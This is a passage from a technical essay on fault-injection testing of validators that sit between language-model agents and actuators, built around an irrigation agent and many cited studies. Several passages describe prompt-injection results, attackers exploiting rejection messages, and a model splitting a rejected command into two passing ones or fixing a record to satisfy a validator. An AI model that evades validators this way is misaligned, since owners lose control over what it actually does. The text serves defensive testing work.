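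Ahn and Kim argue that one starting scenario is enough because each mutation corresponds to one condition. That is enough to show whether each validator can detect at least one violation of its condition, but not whether it detects every violation. For example, the invalid link was the text `not-a-valid-url`, and a check that catches it may still accept a well-formed link to the wrong page. The mutations also changed fields of an existing record, so they could not reveal parser faults.

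In a separate experiment, Ahn and Kim removed the validation code and relied on the full set of rules in the model's prompt. In 30 runs with hostile requests, half for stock recommendations and half for internal data, all 30 answers broke a rule and reached the reader, compared with none when the validation code was in place.

Tests that inject one mutation at a time miss faults that need two conditions at once. Suppose the owner of the irrigation agent now lets the program add a missing final bracket, but the repaired command skips the validator. A truncated command for valve 2 still produces a legal watering, and the validator still rejects a complete command for valve 7, so both tests pass. Only a truncated command for valve 7 exposes the fault.

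They also miss sequences of commands. Six commands of 600 seconds each can water bed 2 for an hour, and each is legal because the contract limits individual waterings but not the total. If two commands arrive almost together, the validator may also check the valve state for both before the driver has acted on either, approve both, and let two valves open. No case in the table would show this, because each one sends a single command to a system at rest.

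### Outputs that pass every check

Unlike the other bad outputs, the command in case 20 meets the contract, so the tester should expect the wrong valve to open. If the program blocks the command, it is enforcing an unwritten rule, and the tester should find out what that rule is.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured the damage valid-but-wrong outputs cause in agents with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. After the model generated its first tool call, an injector replaced one argument with a wrong value that still satisfied the schema, such as Manchester for London, another patient's number or a date 180 days off. Gurram paired each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task and model. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence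 interval 18.4 to 25.5).

The paired clean runs matter because the agents often failed even without the injection, and a reader might otherwise blame the injected argument for all 74.5%. In 286 pairs the task failed only with the injection, and in 47 it failed only without it, which gives some indication of how much the agents vary from run to run. In 157 of the 286, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

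Where the altered call ran without errors, the increase was 44.7 points. Gurram treats this larger figure as descriptive because it covers only pairs selected by what happened in the injected run. Two of the seven models showed almost no effect, for reasons other than robustness. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no tool call in 165 of its 175 injected runs, so there was usually no argument to replace, and most of GPT-4o-mini's calls were already invalid.

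The measured effect also depended heavily on the scoring method. Gurram's scoring compared the executed calls and reported values with the correct ones. The effect was 2.5 points when a panel of three language models compared only the final answers with short task descriptions, and minus 3.2 points with a simple text-matching rule. An answer about the weather in Manchester can look correct to a judge told only that the task was a weather report. Similarly, in the garden, the agent's message that it has "watered the dry bed" is no evidence of which valve opened.

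A monitor that reacted to repeated tool errors did not help either. It fired on 3.2% of the runs with a wrong argument and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one. All these figures come from older models, since replaced by newer ones, and from one test program, which did not show the models the parameter schemas. Gurram also withdrew an estimate from earlier versions of the preprint, a 0.62 probability that an error would propagate, after finding that the scoring code did not measure propagation. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but its size may well differ in another system. The irrigation agent would have less chance to recover than Gurram's agents, which could often repeat a query, because it cannot take back water it has already put on the wrong bed.

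The owner can make this class smaller by adding conditions to the contract. Gurram suggests comparing the executed arguments with the original request, for example the city it names. The irrigation contract could require a low moisture reading from a bed before its valve opens, which would make case 20 out-of-contract if bed 3 is wet. But a sensor stuck on "dry" would still let the command through. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, separate errors that raise a signal, such as malformed arguments, from plausible wrong outputs that don't. In their benchmark, an additional verification step reduced undetected wrong outputs to 0.0%. This shows that such a step can work, but because they designed the faults themselves, it doesn't show that the step would catch mistakes nobody foresaw.

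### What models get wrong, and what schemas prevent

A table derived from the contract doesn't show which of its faults occur in practice. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, asked six leading models of the time to extract data from PDF documents into JSON. Of 210 attempts, 103 produced no valid output:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Empty reply | 41 |
| Comma before a closing bracket | 31 |
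| Document too long for the provider | 20 |
| Truncated JSON | 9 |
| Input too long for the model | 2 |

When the GPT models failed, they returned only empty replies, while the misplaced commas came from Claude and Gemini models. Failure also depended heavily on the length of the form. None of the 42 attempts at a 369-field form succeeded, but all 40 attempts at a 13-field form by models that could read the documents were valid. An irrigation command has three fields, so malformed replies from a leading model are probably rare.

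Short replies seem to break the contract more often than they fail to parse. Ahn and Kim connected three commercial models to their briefing agent and received 269 replies. Two did not parse, and another 33 parsed but broke the contract for the answer's structure. The models were older, and a briefing is more complicated than a valve command, so the ratio between the two kinds of failure is more informative than their individual rates.

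Many operators now use constrained decoding to prevent such errors. A language model builds its reply from short pieces of text called tokens, assigning a probability to each possible next one. Before each token is chosen, constrained decoding removes every option that would violate a given grammar. After `"valve": `, for example, a grammar for the irrigation contract would leave only the digits 1 to 4, while a general JSON grammar would permit any number or piece of text there. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* reports that a grammar built from the specific schema produced more conforming outputs than a general JSON grammar, which did better than no constraint.

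Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks with and without a schema constraint. Each model's outputs matched the schema on 11 to 14 tasks without the constraint and on all 14 with it. Two models that had written prices as text wrote them as numbers under the constraint, with the correct values. Other mistakes remained. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model only ever called the search, which the schema allowed because it required at least one call. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

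A constraint can also turn a visible error into a less visible one. In *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026), Gemma 4 12B had to write long nested lists of records belonging to several customers. Without a constraint, it closed a bracket too early in 14 of 24 outputs. A grammar that enforced the structure removed this error, but 13 of those 14 outputs now left out all 24 records of one customer. Adding the number of customers to the grammar made every output correct, so a stricter contract helped here as it did with the moisture rule.

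Something similar could happen in the garden. The irrigation contract permits only "open" and "close", so a model under a schema constraint has to output one of them even when no bed needs water. Without the constraint, it might output a sentence explaining that no water is needed, which the parser would reject harmlessly. An owner who uses constrained decoding should therefore add a "do nothing" action to the contract.

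Some malformed replies remain possible even with a constraint. The model can reach its length limit before the object is complete. *TruncProof* (2026) presents a method for finishing the JSON correctly within a fixed number of tokens. The provider may also return a refusal instead of a command, or reject the schema itself. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their experiment with the providers' own schema modes, valid outputs fell from 107 to 77 of 210, partly because all the providers rejected the résumé schema, which had worked in 26 of 42 attempts when given as a plain instruction. The irrigation schema is too simple to cause this, but its pipeline could still receive an error message where it expects a command.

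### Whether a fault has to be likely

Testers disagree about how realistic an injected fault should be. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gives nearly every fault a realistic source, such as a truncated payload for a partial response or a version mismatch for a changed data format. These are faults in tool responses, but the idea also applies to model outputs. Realistic faults help when the aim is to estimate an agent's performance in production, because a benchmark full of faults that never occur would give a misleading score. They also keep developers from spending weeks on problems that exist only in the test.

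A validator test needs to cover even unlikely outputs, because the contract requires the program to block valve 7 however rarely a model names it. Running one more case takes a fraction of a second. Estimates of likelihood also go out of date when someone changes the model or switches off the schema constraint. They are even less useful when an attacker can place text in the agent's input, because the attacker looks for harmful outputs regardless of how often they occur in normal use.

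A fault case needs a possible route to the injection point and a definite expected result. A date object injected as part of a record has no such route. Likelihood is still useful for deciding what to test first, and real replies are a better guide to it than intuition. They also contain mistakes that the contract doesn't suggest, such as the attack text in Yang's lamp labels. A tester can add such replies to the table after working out from the contract what the pipeline should have done with each one.

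## What a validator does with a bad output

When a command breaks the contract, the program still has to do something with it. Take a reply that opens valve 2 for 900 seconds while all valves are shut and bed 2 is dry. The contract's limit is 600 seconds. Programs respond to such an output in five ways, with quite different results for the garden:

| Response | What the program does | What bed 2 gets |
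|---|---|---|
| Reject | drops the command | no water |
| Repair | cuts 900 to 600 and runs the command | 600 seconds of water |
| Ask again | reports the error to the model and waits for a new reply | whatever the next accepted reply requests |
| Substitute | runs a different command, such as "close valve 2" | no water, but the driver receives a command |
| Let through | runs the command unchanged | 900 seconds of water |

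Repair and substitution both run a command that the model did not write in its bad reply. Repair derives the command from that reply, so a different bad reply can lead to a different command. Substitution uses a command from elsewhere, such as a fixed safe action or the last command that passed validation.

Programs also combine these responses, for instance by asking the model twice more and then rejecting the output if it is still bad. A fault case therefore needs an expected response as well as an expected valve position. If the contract calls for rejection and the program clips 900 to 600, the program fails the test even though the watering is within the limit.

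Rejecting a bad output leaves the system in its current state, which may not be safe. If valve 2 is already open and the model sends a "close" command without its final bracket, a strict parser rejects the command and the water runs until the timer ends.

### Repair can create a command

A program can repair an output by converting a value to the right type, filling in a default, clipping a number to its range or completing broken text. Repairs that seem harmless individually can together produce a command from an incomplete reply. Suppose the reply breaks off after `{"action": "open", "valve": 2`. A library adds the missing brace, and the program fills in a default duration of 300 seconds. The valve then opens for five minutes, although the reply contained no duration.

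Clipping can also reverse or distort a command. A duration of 0 probably means no water, but clipping raises it to 1 and opens the valve. A duration of 60,000 probably means one minute, written in milliseconds instead of seconds, but after clipping the bed is watered for ten minutes.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) rules out this kind of guessing in its design for robots controlled by a language model. A human operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits, and a gate made of ordinary code checks every proposed action against it. Before that check, a normalizer translates the model's output into a common format. It must not replace an unknown object with the nearest known one, or take a destination from text the robot happened to see. A missing or ambiguous field leads to a rejection or a request for clarification. Under the same rule,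 the irrigation program could not change valve 5 to valve 4.

Some repairs are still worth allowing. Rejecting a correct command because it is inside code-block markers means a skipped watering or another model call. Removing the markers adds no information, while filling in a duration does, so an owner could reasonably permit the first and forbid the second. The repaired command should then go through the whole validator. The tester should record the exact expected command in the fault case, because a test that accepts any legal watering would miss the clipped 60,000.

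### Asking the model again

If the program asks again, the rejection message becomes part of the model's next input and can change its proposal. If the message gives the limit as 600 seconds, the model may propose 600, although 90 would have been enough. It may also split the watering into two 450-second commands, which each pass the validator but together deliver the 900 seconds it rejected.

A validator's messages can also help, as Sohail and Haider's work on a business agent suggested. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives another example, from a simulated chemical plant. When the plant develops a fault, such as a failed pump, a language model proposes up to three operator commands. If a validator rejects the proposal, the model can try again, up to four proposals in all. In the later version of the experiment, the feedback also includes the attempt number and the plans already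 rejected.

In four scenarios, a single pump failed and a standby pump was available. Without a validator, Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the four models, did nothing in any of them. With a rule-based validator, which required the model to document its evidence and procedure, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes every time. Filtering can only remove commands, so it cannot explain why the model began issuing them. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record and the feedback guided the model, but the planning step may also have differed, and they did not separate these influences.

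The model can also satisfy a validator without changing the action. The rule-based validator often rejected proposals because their accompanying records were incomplete or cited missing evidence. If the model corrected the record but left the commands alone, the validator checked the record again. This is reasonable when only the record was wrong, but an acceptance after a rejection doesn't show that the model found a better action, so a tester should compare the commands in the two proposals.

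Detailed messages are a risk when an attacker can influence the model. Chepuri and Srivastava's gate returns reason codes that help an operator find the cause of a rejection, such as an object outside the mission's scope. Their planned attack tests compare attackers who can see these codes with attackers who can't, because the codes may reveal which part of a plan to change.

Retries also take time. With GPT-5 nano, the average decision in the later *OperAItor* experiment took 8 seconds without a validator, 28 with the rule-based one and 118 with one that simulated the plant. The delays did no harm because the simulated plant didn't change during these decisions. In a garden, conditions keep changing, so the program has to look up the valve state again for every new reply.

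A test of this response should therefore include the request sent after the rejection. The tester checks that the model received the error message, that the message describes the right violation, and that the program stops retrying after the permitted number of attempts.

### A substitute is also an action

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested substitution on a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture of two liquids. Every five minutes, a language model proposes purity targets for the top and bottom of the column, and ordinary controllers adjust the flows to reach them. Before a target takes effect, a safety gate copies the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead and checks nine limits. If the copy crosses a limit, the gate blocks the proposal and sends the last accepted target instead. It also blocks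 the proposal if the simulation fails to finish.

The gate limited the damage from one recurring mistake. At one operating point, in six of ten runs without the gate, the model replaced the specified purity target with whatever purity the drifting column had reached. The gate reduced the median accumulated error from 6.40 to 0.49 and the 95th percentile from 11.46 to 0.77.

But the gate didn't bring the column back to its specification. Each early step of the drift was small enough to pass the 30-minute check, so the last accepted target had already drifted by the time the gate intervened. In one case, the gate then also blocked the model's return to the specification, because such a sudden change would have required a physically impossible flow. A one-line change to the prompt eliminated the drift in all ten runs of a separate check.

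Rosenthal then ran 250 simulations, 200 of them with the gate, which blocked 590 proposals:

| What happened after the block | Blocks |
|---|---|
| The gate replaced an off-specification target with the specified one | 318 |
| The gate replaced the specified target with the same target | 221 |
| No accepted target existed yet, so the run ended | 51 |

In the 221 cases, the log recorded a block but the controllers received exactly the target that the gate had blocked, so counting blocks would overstate the number of prevented commands by 221. Rosenthal attributes 534 of the 590 blocks to the specified purity lying exactly on a safety limit, which made a tiny overshoot count as a violation. At one operating point, this overlap ended all 50 runs at the first proposal. These numbers come from one simulated column and one main model, but a blocked command can still get through wherever a program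 chooses a substitute without checking it.

Repeating the last accepted command would be a poor choice for the garden, because "Open valve 2 for 90 seconds" describes an event, and sending it twice doubles the water. Repeating a purity target changes little because the target describes a condition to maintain. "Close all valves" is a better substitute, but it is still an actuation. It can cut short a legal watering of bed 4, and it can keep the whole garden dry if the model keeps sending bad commands.

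When a program replaces a bad output with a substitute command, the tester should expect the actuator to receive that specific command exactly once, rather than no command at all. The tester should run the test from every relevant starting state.

### How often programs let bad outputs through

A program can let a bad output through because nobody wrote a check, because the check covers only some cases, or because other code ignores the check's result. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how common these gaps are at 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems. A call site is a place in the code where a program calls a model and acts on its reply.

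Missing checks are hard to find because they leave no trace in the code. Someone who reads the code first also tends to accept its omissions. Weng and colleagues therefore had separate language-model agents reconstruct two contracts for each task that a call site performs:

- One agent described what the model call had to achieve, without describing how the code checked it.
- Another agent saw only this description and derived the expected contract from it.
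- A third agent saw only the code and listed the conditions that the program actually imposed.
- A fourth agent compared the two contracts.

The expected contract could include a condition only if a concrete failure could occur without it, it blocked no legitimate behaviour, and the other conditions did not already imply it. Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work, in full or by sample, and made 17,428 judgments. They could not see the code when they reviewed the expected contracts and checked whether the descriptions were neutral.

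At 82% of call sites, code checked something both before and after the model call, but only 26 of the 492 sites with a usable expected contract (5.3%) met every condition in it. The median site met a third of its conditions. Of the 2,699 expected conditions, 63% were unmet, mostly because the program checked the right property but only for some values, situations or paths. Conditions on the model's reply were unmet most often, at 72%.

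The types of check help explain this, because more of them served to get a usable reply than to refuse a bad one. Among the conditions that code imposed after a call, 557 dealt with extracting and tidying the reply and 479 with handling errors and retrying. Only 114 compared a value with a permitted set or range, the check that would reject valve 7.

The 5.3% figure sounds worse than it is, because a single unmet condition disqualifies a site. It also depends on the contracts, which another team might have written somewhat differently. Most gaps had no route to serious harm. The researchers screened all 1,697 by hand and excluded 83%, for example because a later check stopped the bad value. In the end, they found 114 gaps where enforcing the missing condition would break or narrow a route to harm. They grouped these into 60 mechanisms, each of which a single fix could address.

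The researchers used fault injection to test each mechanism, passing the predicted bad value directly to the program's real code without calling a model. They then tried to make a real model produce the value, using up to ten different approaches per mechanism. Of the 60 mechanisms, 38 triggered, 36 through a model and two that needed no model call. Of the other 22, the model or its provider declined to produce the bad value in 15 cases, the model made no mistake in three, and four tests could not finish. A refusal by the model protects the program only until someone switches models. The tests used one substitute model, so 38 of 60 isn't a failure rate for these systems in ordinary use.

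Some of the 38 required no attacker. In all five runs, JARVIS, a system in which a model selects tools for a task, executed a tool outside the candidate list because the model invented an identifier that happened to exist elsewhere in the catalogue. Codewhale, a coding agent, runs text as Python when it finds a particular marker in the model's reply. In one run, the model mentioned the marker while explaining why it was refusing a request, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

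Weng and colleagues wrote patches of between 1 and 366 lines that enforced the missing conditions. The patches stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and a variation of it in 35. They closed 23 of the mechanisms completely and left some risk in the other 15, often because the decision required judgment about meaning or because the program had no firm boundary around the code it ran. Missing checks are therefore often easy to add once someone has identified them, although a patch that stops one bad output may not stop similar ones.

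### When the check itself fails

A check can also end without accepting or rejecting the output. The validator may crash, its lookup of the valve state may time out, or, if the validator is a language model, its reply may be unreadable. A fail-closed program then blocks the action, and a fail-open program lets it through. The terms refer to the action, not the valve, so a fail-closed program that blocks a "close" command leaves the valve open.

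Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional policy check that fails open. Before a tool call runs, a model judges it against a security policy and must answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". Weng and colleagues found that the program allows the call if the answer is empty or doesn't parse, or if the request to the model fails. Two later guards would block the call if the checker reported an error, but the checker returns an ordinary approval instead.

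STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests a reply of "Yes." or "No.", with a reason number after a "No". The code checks only whether the reply starts with "No", so it treats a lowercase "no" or a refusal worded differently as approval. If the call raises an error, the same function rejects the topic. A tester who only disconnected the model would conclude that the check fails closed and miss the far more likely case of a reply with unexpected wording.

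In skyvern, a browser agent, the policy engine denied the click in every test run, but the code that dispatches browser actions never reads that decision, so the denial has no effect. A test that checked only the policy engine's decision would miss this fault. The tester also has to check what happens to the command afterward.

Weng and colleagues found 146 fail-open gaps in 30 of the 40 systems. Enforcing the missing condition would have narrowed a route to harm in only one of them and broken the route in none. By this measure, fail-open handling is common but not often dangerous. However, the screening excluded faults that need a non-default setting, so it probably left out faults in optional checks like Gemini CLI's.

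Error-handling code is easy to leave untested because it rarely runs. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) argued for testing it in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, an analysis of production failures in distributed data systems. For the irrigation program, this means adding fault cases in which the valve-state lookup times out, the validator raises an exception, or the contract file is missing. All three cases can use the same bad reply, but each runs different code.

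The argument for failing open is that it keeps the system available. If the valve-state lookup breaks during a hot week, a fail-closed program blocks every watering and the plants die. Failing closed also lets anyone who can break the check stop the watering. Chepuri and Srivastava list a similar attack on robots, in which false warnings keep a robot stopped without putting it in an unsafe state. They also point out that a gate that rejects every action is secure but useless.

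This is a good argument for allowing some actions when the check fails, but not all of them. The owner can decide in advance which few remain available. The irrigation program could always accept "close all valves", and a simple timer could give each bed two minutes of water a day without using the model. Chepuri and Srivastava's signed missions are one way to record such decisions. A mission can already include alternatives, such as two approved corridors, and the model cannot add a third after the operator signs. An operator could list emergency actions in the same way.

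Authorising emergency actions in advance also limits which actions a false alarm can trigger. A sign in front of the robot's camera that falsely announces an emergency cannot add an action to the mission, but it might trigger one that the operator authorised. Someone who repeatedly triggers "close all valves" can still dry out the garden. The fallback therefore needs its own fault cases, including single and repeated false alarms.

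In a preliminary test by Chepuri and Srivastava, two models followed a planted instruction to change the mission in 109 of 240 attempts, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. This result is encouraging, but the design nearly guarantees it because the gate compares each action with fixed, signed values. The test doesn't show what happens to the robot's work when the gate is unavailable.

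### Comparing types of validator

*OperAItor* allows a more direct comparison, because Vyas and Mercangöz ran the same 20 plant faults with five validation set-ups. All five first reject malformed requests, unknown commands and values outside the permitted range. The differences between them therefore concern commands that pass the basic contract but may still be wrong for the plant:

- **No further validation:** the program runs the first command that passes the basic check.
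- **LLM judge:** a second call to the same model reviews the proposal.
- **Digital twin:** a copy of the simulated plant predicts the next 30 minutes.
- **Rules:** ordinary code checks the evidence, the hazard, the model's authority and the required procedure.
- **Rules and simulation:** a 30-minute prediction follows the rule checks.

If every attempt fails, the judge and both rule-based set-ups send no new command. The digital twin can still send the best proposal if it predicts that the proposal will give a better result than doing nothing. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, compared with 18 without any agent.

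| Model | No further validation | LLM judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, decisions on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, decisions on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, decisions on new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

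The rules helped the weakest model most. The LLM judge was the least convincing check, with worse results in two rows and slightly better results in one. A judge that uses the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one stop means very little. The set-ups also differed in what they did after a rejection, and possibly in planning, so the table compares whole systems rather than isolated checks.

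One of the plant faults, a leaking drum, shows why a range check isn't enough. Without further validation, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, a permitted command that made the plant withdraw more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 when no agent intervened. The digital twin instead selected a lower throughput and a higher temperature target, which preserved the liquid until the leak ended. The twin had the advantage of an exact copy of the simulated plant, which isn't possible for a real plant.

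For the irrigation agent, ordinary code is enough to block a command for valve 7 or an output with a missing bracket. A simulation or a moisture rule becomes useful for commands such as watering the wrong bed. For those commands, a tester has to judge the validator by what happens to the beds, because a high number of rejections could mean that it stops many mistakes or that it blocks many good commands.

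### What else a rejected command can change

A rejected command can cause problems elsewhere in the program even if every valve stays shut. The table lists six places to check, with an example of what can go wrong in each.

| Place | Possible fault after a rejection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored state | the program recorded valve 2 as open before validation | it refuses the next legal opening |
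| Queue | the rejected command stays in the queue | it runs after a restart |
| Retry count | the count never resets, or never rises | the program stops accepting commands, or asks the model forever |
| Conversation context | the model never receives the error | it assumes that bed 2 is wet |
| Log | the entry records a watering, or omits the reason for rejection | the owner investigates the wrong problem |
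| Alarm | no alarm after repeated rejections, or one for every typing error | the gardener hears nothing, or stops listening |

The tester can save a copy of the stored state, queue and counters before each fault case and compare it with the state afterwards. Some differences are correct, such as a new log entry or a retry count that is one higher, so the expected result should list them. Rosenthal's gate is a useful model for the log. For every block, it records the rejected proposal, the limit that caused the block, the distance from all nine limits and the substitute. Those details made it possible to find the 221 blocks that changed nothing.

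Another useful check is to send a valid command for bed 2 straight after the fault case. If the program refuses it, the bad output has probably left a false valve state or an exhausted retry count. If bed 2 gets water twice, an old command may still have been in the queue. A queued command may run only when the program restarts, so the tester should restart the program at least once before recording that nothing happened.

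## What "the actuator was not reached" means

A tester who injects a command for valve 7 and sees no water might report that "the actuator was not reached". This can mean at least five different things. Each claim needs evidence from its own observation point, the place where the test records whether a command passed.

| Claim | What it asserts | Observation point | How it can hold while the next claim fails |
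|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | the validator returned "reject" | validator log | the dispatcher ignores the verdict and calls the opening routine |
| Call | the program did not call the actuator function | mock or spy | an error handler writes the command straight to the serial line, bypassing that function |
| Traffic | no command left the host | network or bus capture | retries keep the program so busy that it stops sending its regular "alive" signal, and the valve controller starts its emergency watering schedule |
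| Device state | no valve changed its state | read-back from the controller | the controller reports the position it last ordered, while grit holds valve 2 open |
| Physical effect | nothing changed in the world | independent sensor, such as a flow meter | (last claim) |

The host is the computer that runs the agent program. A mock replaces the actuator function and only records calls, while a spy records each call and passes it to the real function. A capture records the messages on the network or on the bus, which is the wiring between the host and its devices.

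The fault in the top row occurred in skyvern, where the policy engine denied a click but the code that carried out clicks never read the denial. For the Device Context Protocol, Yang sets the boundary later in the pipeline, counting a call as rejected only if validation refuses it before any byte reaches the device.

Each claim in the table rules out ways of affecting the garden that the claim above it does not. The claim about the physical effect is therefore the strongest for the owner, but it doesn't prove the others. If someone has closed the main tap, the flow meter reads zero even when the validator approves valve 7 and the driver opens valve 3 instead. A tester needs the flow meter reading to check whether a bed got water and the validator log to check whether the validator worked correctly.

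### When the records disagree

Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, encountered several of these gaps on a real machine. A language model wrote recipes for a sputtering system, which builds mirrors from layers about a nanometre thick, and accessed the machine through 17 tools. Every tool that could change something returned as soon as the control software accepted the request, so a "success" reply did not show whether the request had taken effect. If an interlock then blocked the action, this appeared only in the event log.

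Worse, the software accepted one form of the power-supply command and then discarded it without logging anything, so the caller treated the supply as on while it stayed off. A tester who injected a forbidden power command in that form and then checked the supply would find it off, and could easily conclude that the validator had blocked a command it had let through.

Reading back the device state didn't always help either. The power-supply readings were out of date, so in the first session the model could not detect that the machine had failed to start its plasma. Another time, the operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine completed the recipe on an empty holder. One recipe passed validation with no findings but produced a layer pattern about 20% too thick, an error that showed up only under X-rays. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, so the paper is unlikely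 to exaggerate the software's defects.

*From Sensors to Silicon* (2026), a study of small networked devices that repair themselves, includes episodes in which a repair command completed but was designed to have little or no effect. When the system checked the effect before accepting a repair, 1.1% of the accepted repairs had not worked. Without that check, the share was 7.4%. The researchers chose how many commands would be ineffective, so neither percentage carries over to other systems, but the comparison shows that a completed command is poor evidence of a physical change.

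Evidence from outside the device is often hard to get. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that physical interaction often lacks an independent signal that fully shows whether an action succeeded. Sometimes a camera is enough, as with the robot agent in *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution Cycles* (2026), which compares images from before and after an action. If the robot tries to turn off a tap and the water keeps running, the agent treats the tap as still open, whatever command it sent. The irrigation owner could make a similar check with a flow meter on each pipe, since a single meter on the pipe to bed 2 would miss water on bed 3.

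### Interlocks, queries and queues

Suppose valve 4 is open and the validator's lookup of the valve state is broken. The validator approves a command to open valve 2, the program sends it, and the valve controller refuses it because its own interlock allows only one open valve. The claims about device state and physical effect are true, but those about the verdict, the call and the traffic are false. The validator has failed its test, even though the garden is safe. Reporting only "not reached" would hide this failure, and the fault would surface when someone replaced the controller with a cheaper one that has no interlock.

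Status queries cause the opposite problem. The irrigation validator has to query the controller for which valves are open before it can check a command, so a bus capture contains messages even when the validator correctly rejects the command. The tester therefore has to list the message types that can change a valve and check that the host sent none of them, rather than check for no traffic at all. Some queries belong on that list too, because reading a register on some devices also clears an alarm.

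All five claims can be true while a bad command is still waiting in a queue. If the program queues the command because valve 4 is open, every record is clean when the test ends, and bed 2 is watered ten minutes later. The queue can also be inside the controller, in which case the command has already left the host. A claim about the actuator therefore needs a time and a statement about pending work, such as "no opening command by 10:05, and both queues empty". Devices can also keep changing after the last reply. In the sputtering system, an abort call returned long before the machine was safe, because the shutdown it triggered took about 30 seconds.

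### Timeouts

Suppose the program sends "open valve 2 for 90 seconds" and waits five seconds for a confirmation that doesn't arrive. Either the command or the confirmation was lost. The program cannot determine which, and the valve may be open.

Xu studied this situation by crashing the agent program, or dropping or delaying the target's response, after the target had already carried out the action. To establish what had really happened, Xu kept a record of every effect on the target's side, in a separate database from the agent program's ledger, its own list of started and finished actions. The tests used several versions of the program:

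- The full version saved each action in the ledger before sending it, gave it a fixed identity so that the target could recognise a repeat, and consulted the target after a failure. Xu calls this last step reconciliation.
- Another version was identical but had no reconciliation.
- Three simpler versions had neither the ledger entries nor any protection against repeats.

When the program crashed after changing the target but before recording completion, the version without reconciliation could not determine the outcome in any of 100 cases. The target had changed every time, but the ledger had no record of completion, so a tester who took the missing record as proof that the target had not been reached would have been wrong in every case. The full version resolved all 100 cases.

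Each of the three simpler versions also caused more than one effect in 117 of 200 crashes and replayed requests whose outcome was known. The full version and the version without reconciliation never did. An idempotent action has no further effect when requested again. This prevents double watering but doesn't show whether the first watering took place, which is the distinction in the paper's title, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*.

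In a later experiment with lost and delayed responses, the simpler versions repeated 66 of 100 actions. The other 34 all involved one operation, which changed a case's status only if the case still had its old one. The first request changed the status, so the second failed the check. The irrigation rule about open valves does not prevent repeats this way, because valve 2 is shut again after 90 seconds and a repeated command then passes.

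Xu's counts are very clear, but they come from one program and a local database that Xu built. The target's record shows that an operation was committed, which Xu explicitly doesn't equate with harm further downstream, so it supports claims only about the target's state. Certainty also reduced throughput, with the full version handling about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu made the full version fail to save its evidence, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

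A fault-injection test needs a third result besides "blocked" and "passed" for such cases. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines a check that runs after an action and returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is necessary because some systems show a change only after a delay, so a query that finds nothing may have come too early. The check must also be read-only, since the program may have to repeat it. Similarly, after a lost connection, Penkov and colleagues' tool bridge automatically resends queries but never resends a command that could change the machine.

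### Approved calls with unapproved effects

Rollback complicates the definition for databases. Suppose the irrigation program writes every watering to a database, and a bad command adds a row for valve 7. A later check fails, and the database undoes the whole transaction, the group of changes that it saves or discards together. The program called the write function, but the table is the same as before. If the owner cares about lasting changes, the bad command had no effect, unless it also caused something the database can't undo, such as sending an email. Similarly, closing valve 2 again restores the device state but leaves the soil wet.

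*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases a safeguard on this difference between a call and its lasting effects. Its running example is an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The application approves the change and the database reports success, so every check on the call passes. But a trigger, code that the database runs automatically when a table changes, also adds a notification that nobody approved.

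Their Effect Commit Contract compares two collections of changes. Let A be the changes that the application approved before execution, and E the changes that the execution made. The result is one of three:

- exact: the record of E is complete, and E = A
- diverged: the record of E is complete, and E ≠ A
- indeterminate: nobody can establish that the record of E is complete

This gives "not reached" a precise meaning. When the pipeline should reject a command, the approved collection is empty, so the tester has to show that E is empty and that the record would have contained any change within a stated boundary. If the log is empty but its coverage is unknown, the result is indeterminate. The boundary might include the four valves and the watering table but exclude the validator's own log, which should change.

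The researchers' software, EffectMatch, enforces the contract in five steps:

1. It ties the approval to the current state and to a single execution, so that nobody can reuse an old approval.
2. It checks that every route by which the command could make a lasting change is either under observation or blocked. A route that is neither stops the operation.
3. It runs the command in a database transaction, holds the transaction open, and makes any delayed triggers run.
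4. It compares the recorded changes with the approved ones, and saves them only if they match.
5. It stores the decision, so that later tasks don't continue on the strength of the database's "success".

The experiments compared EffectMatch with direct execution and with an existing kind of safeguard. For the database tasks, the safeguard was a set of rules that inspected the command. For the business tasks (shopping, customer support and travel), it was a program that discarded all changes if a tool reported an error. The table shows how many wrong outcomes each method saved.

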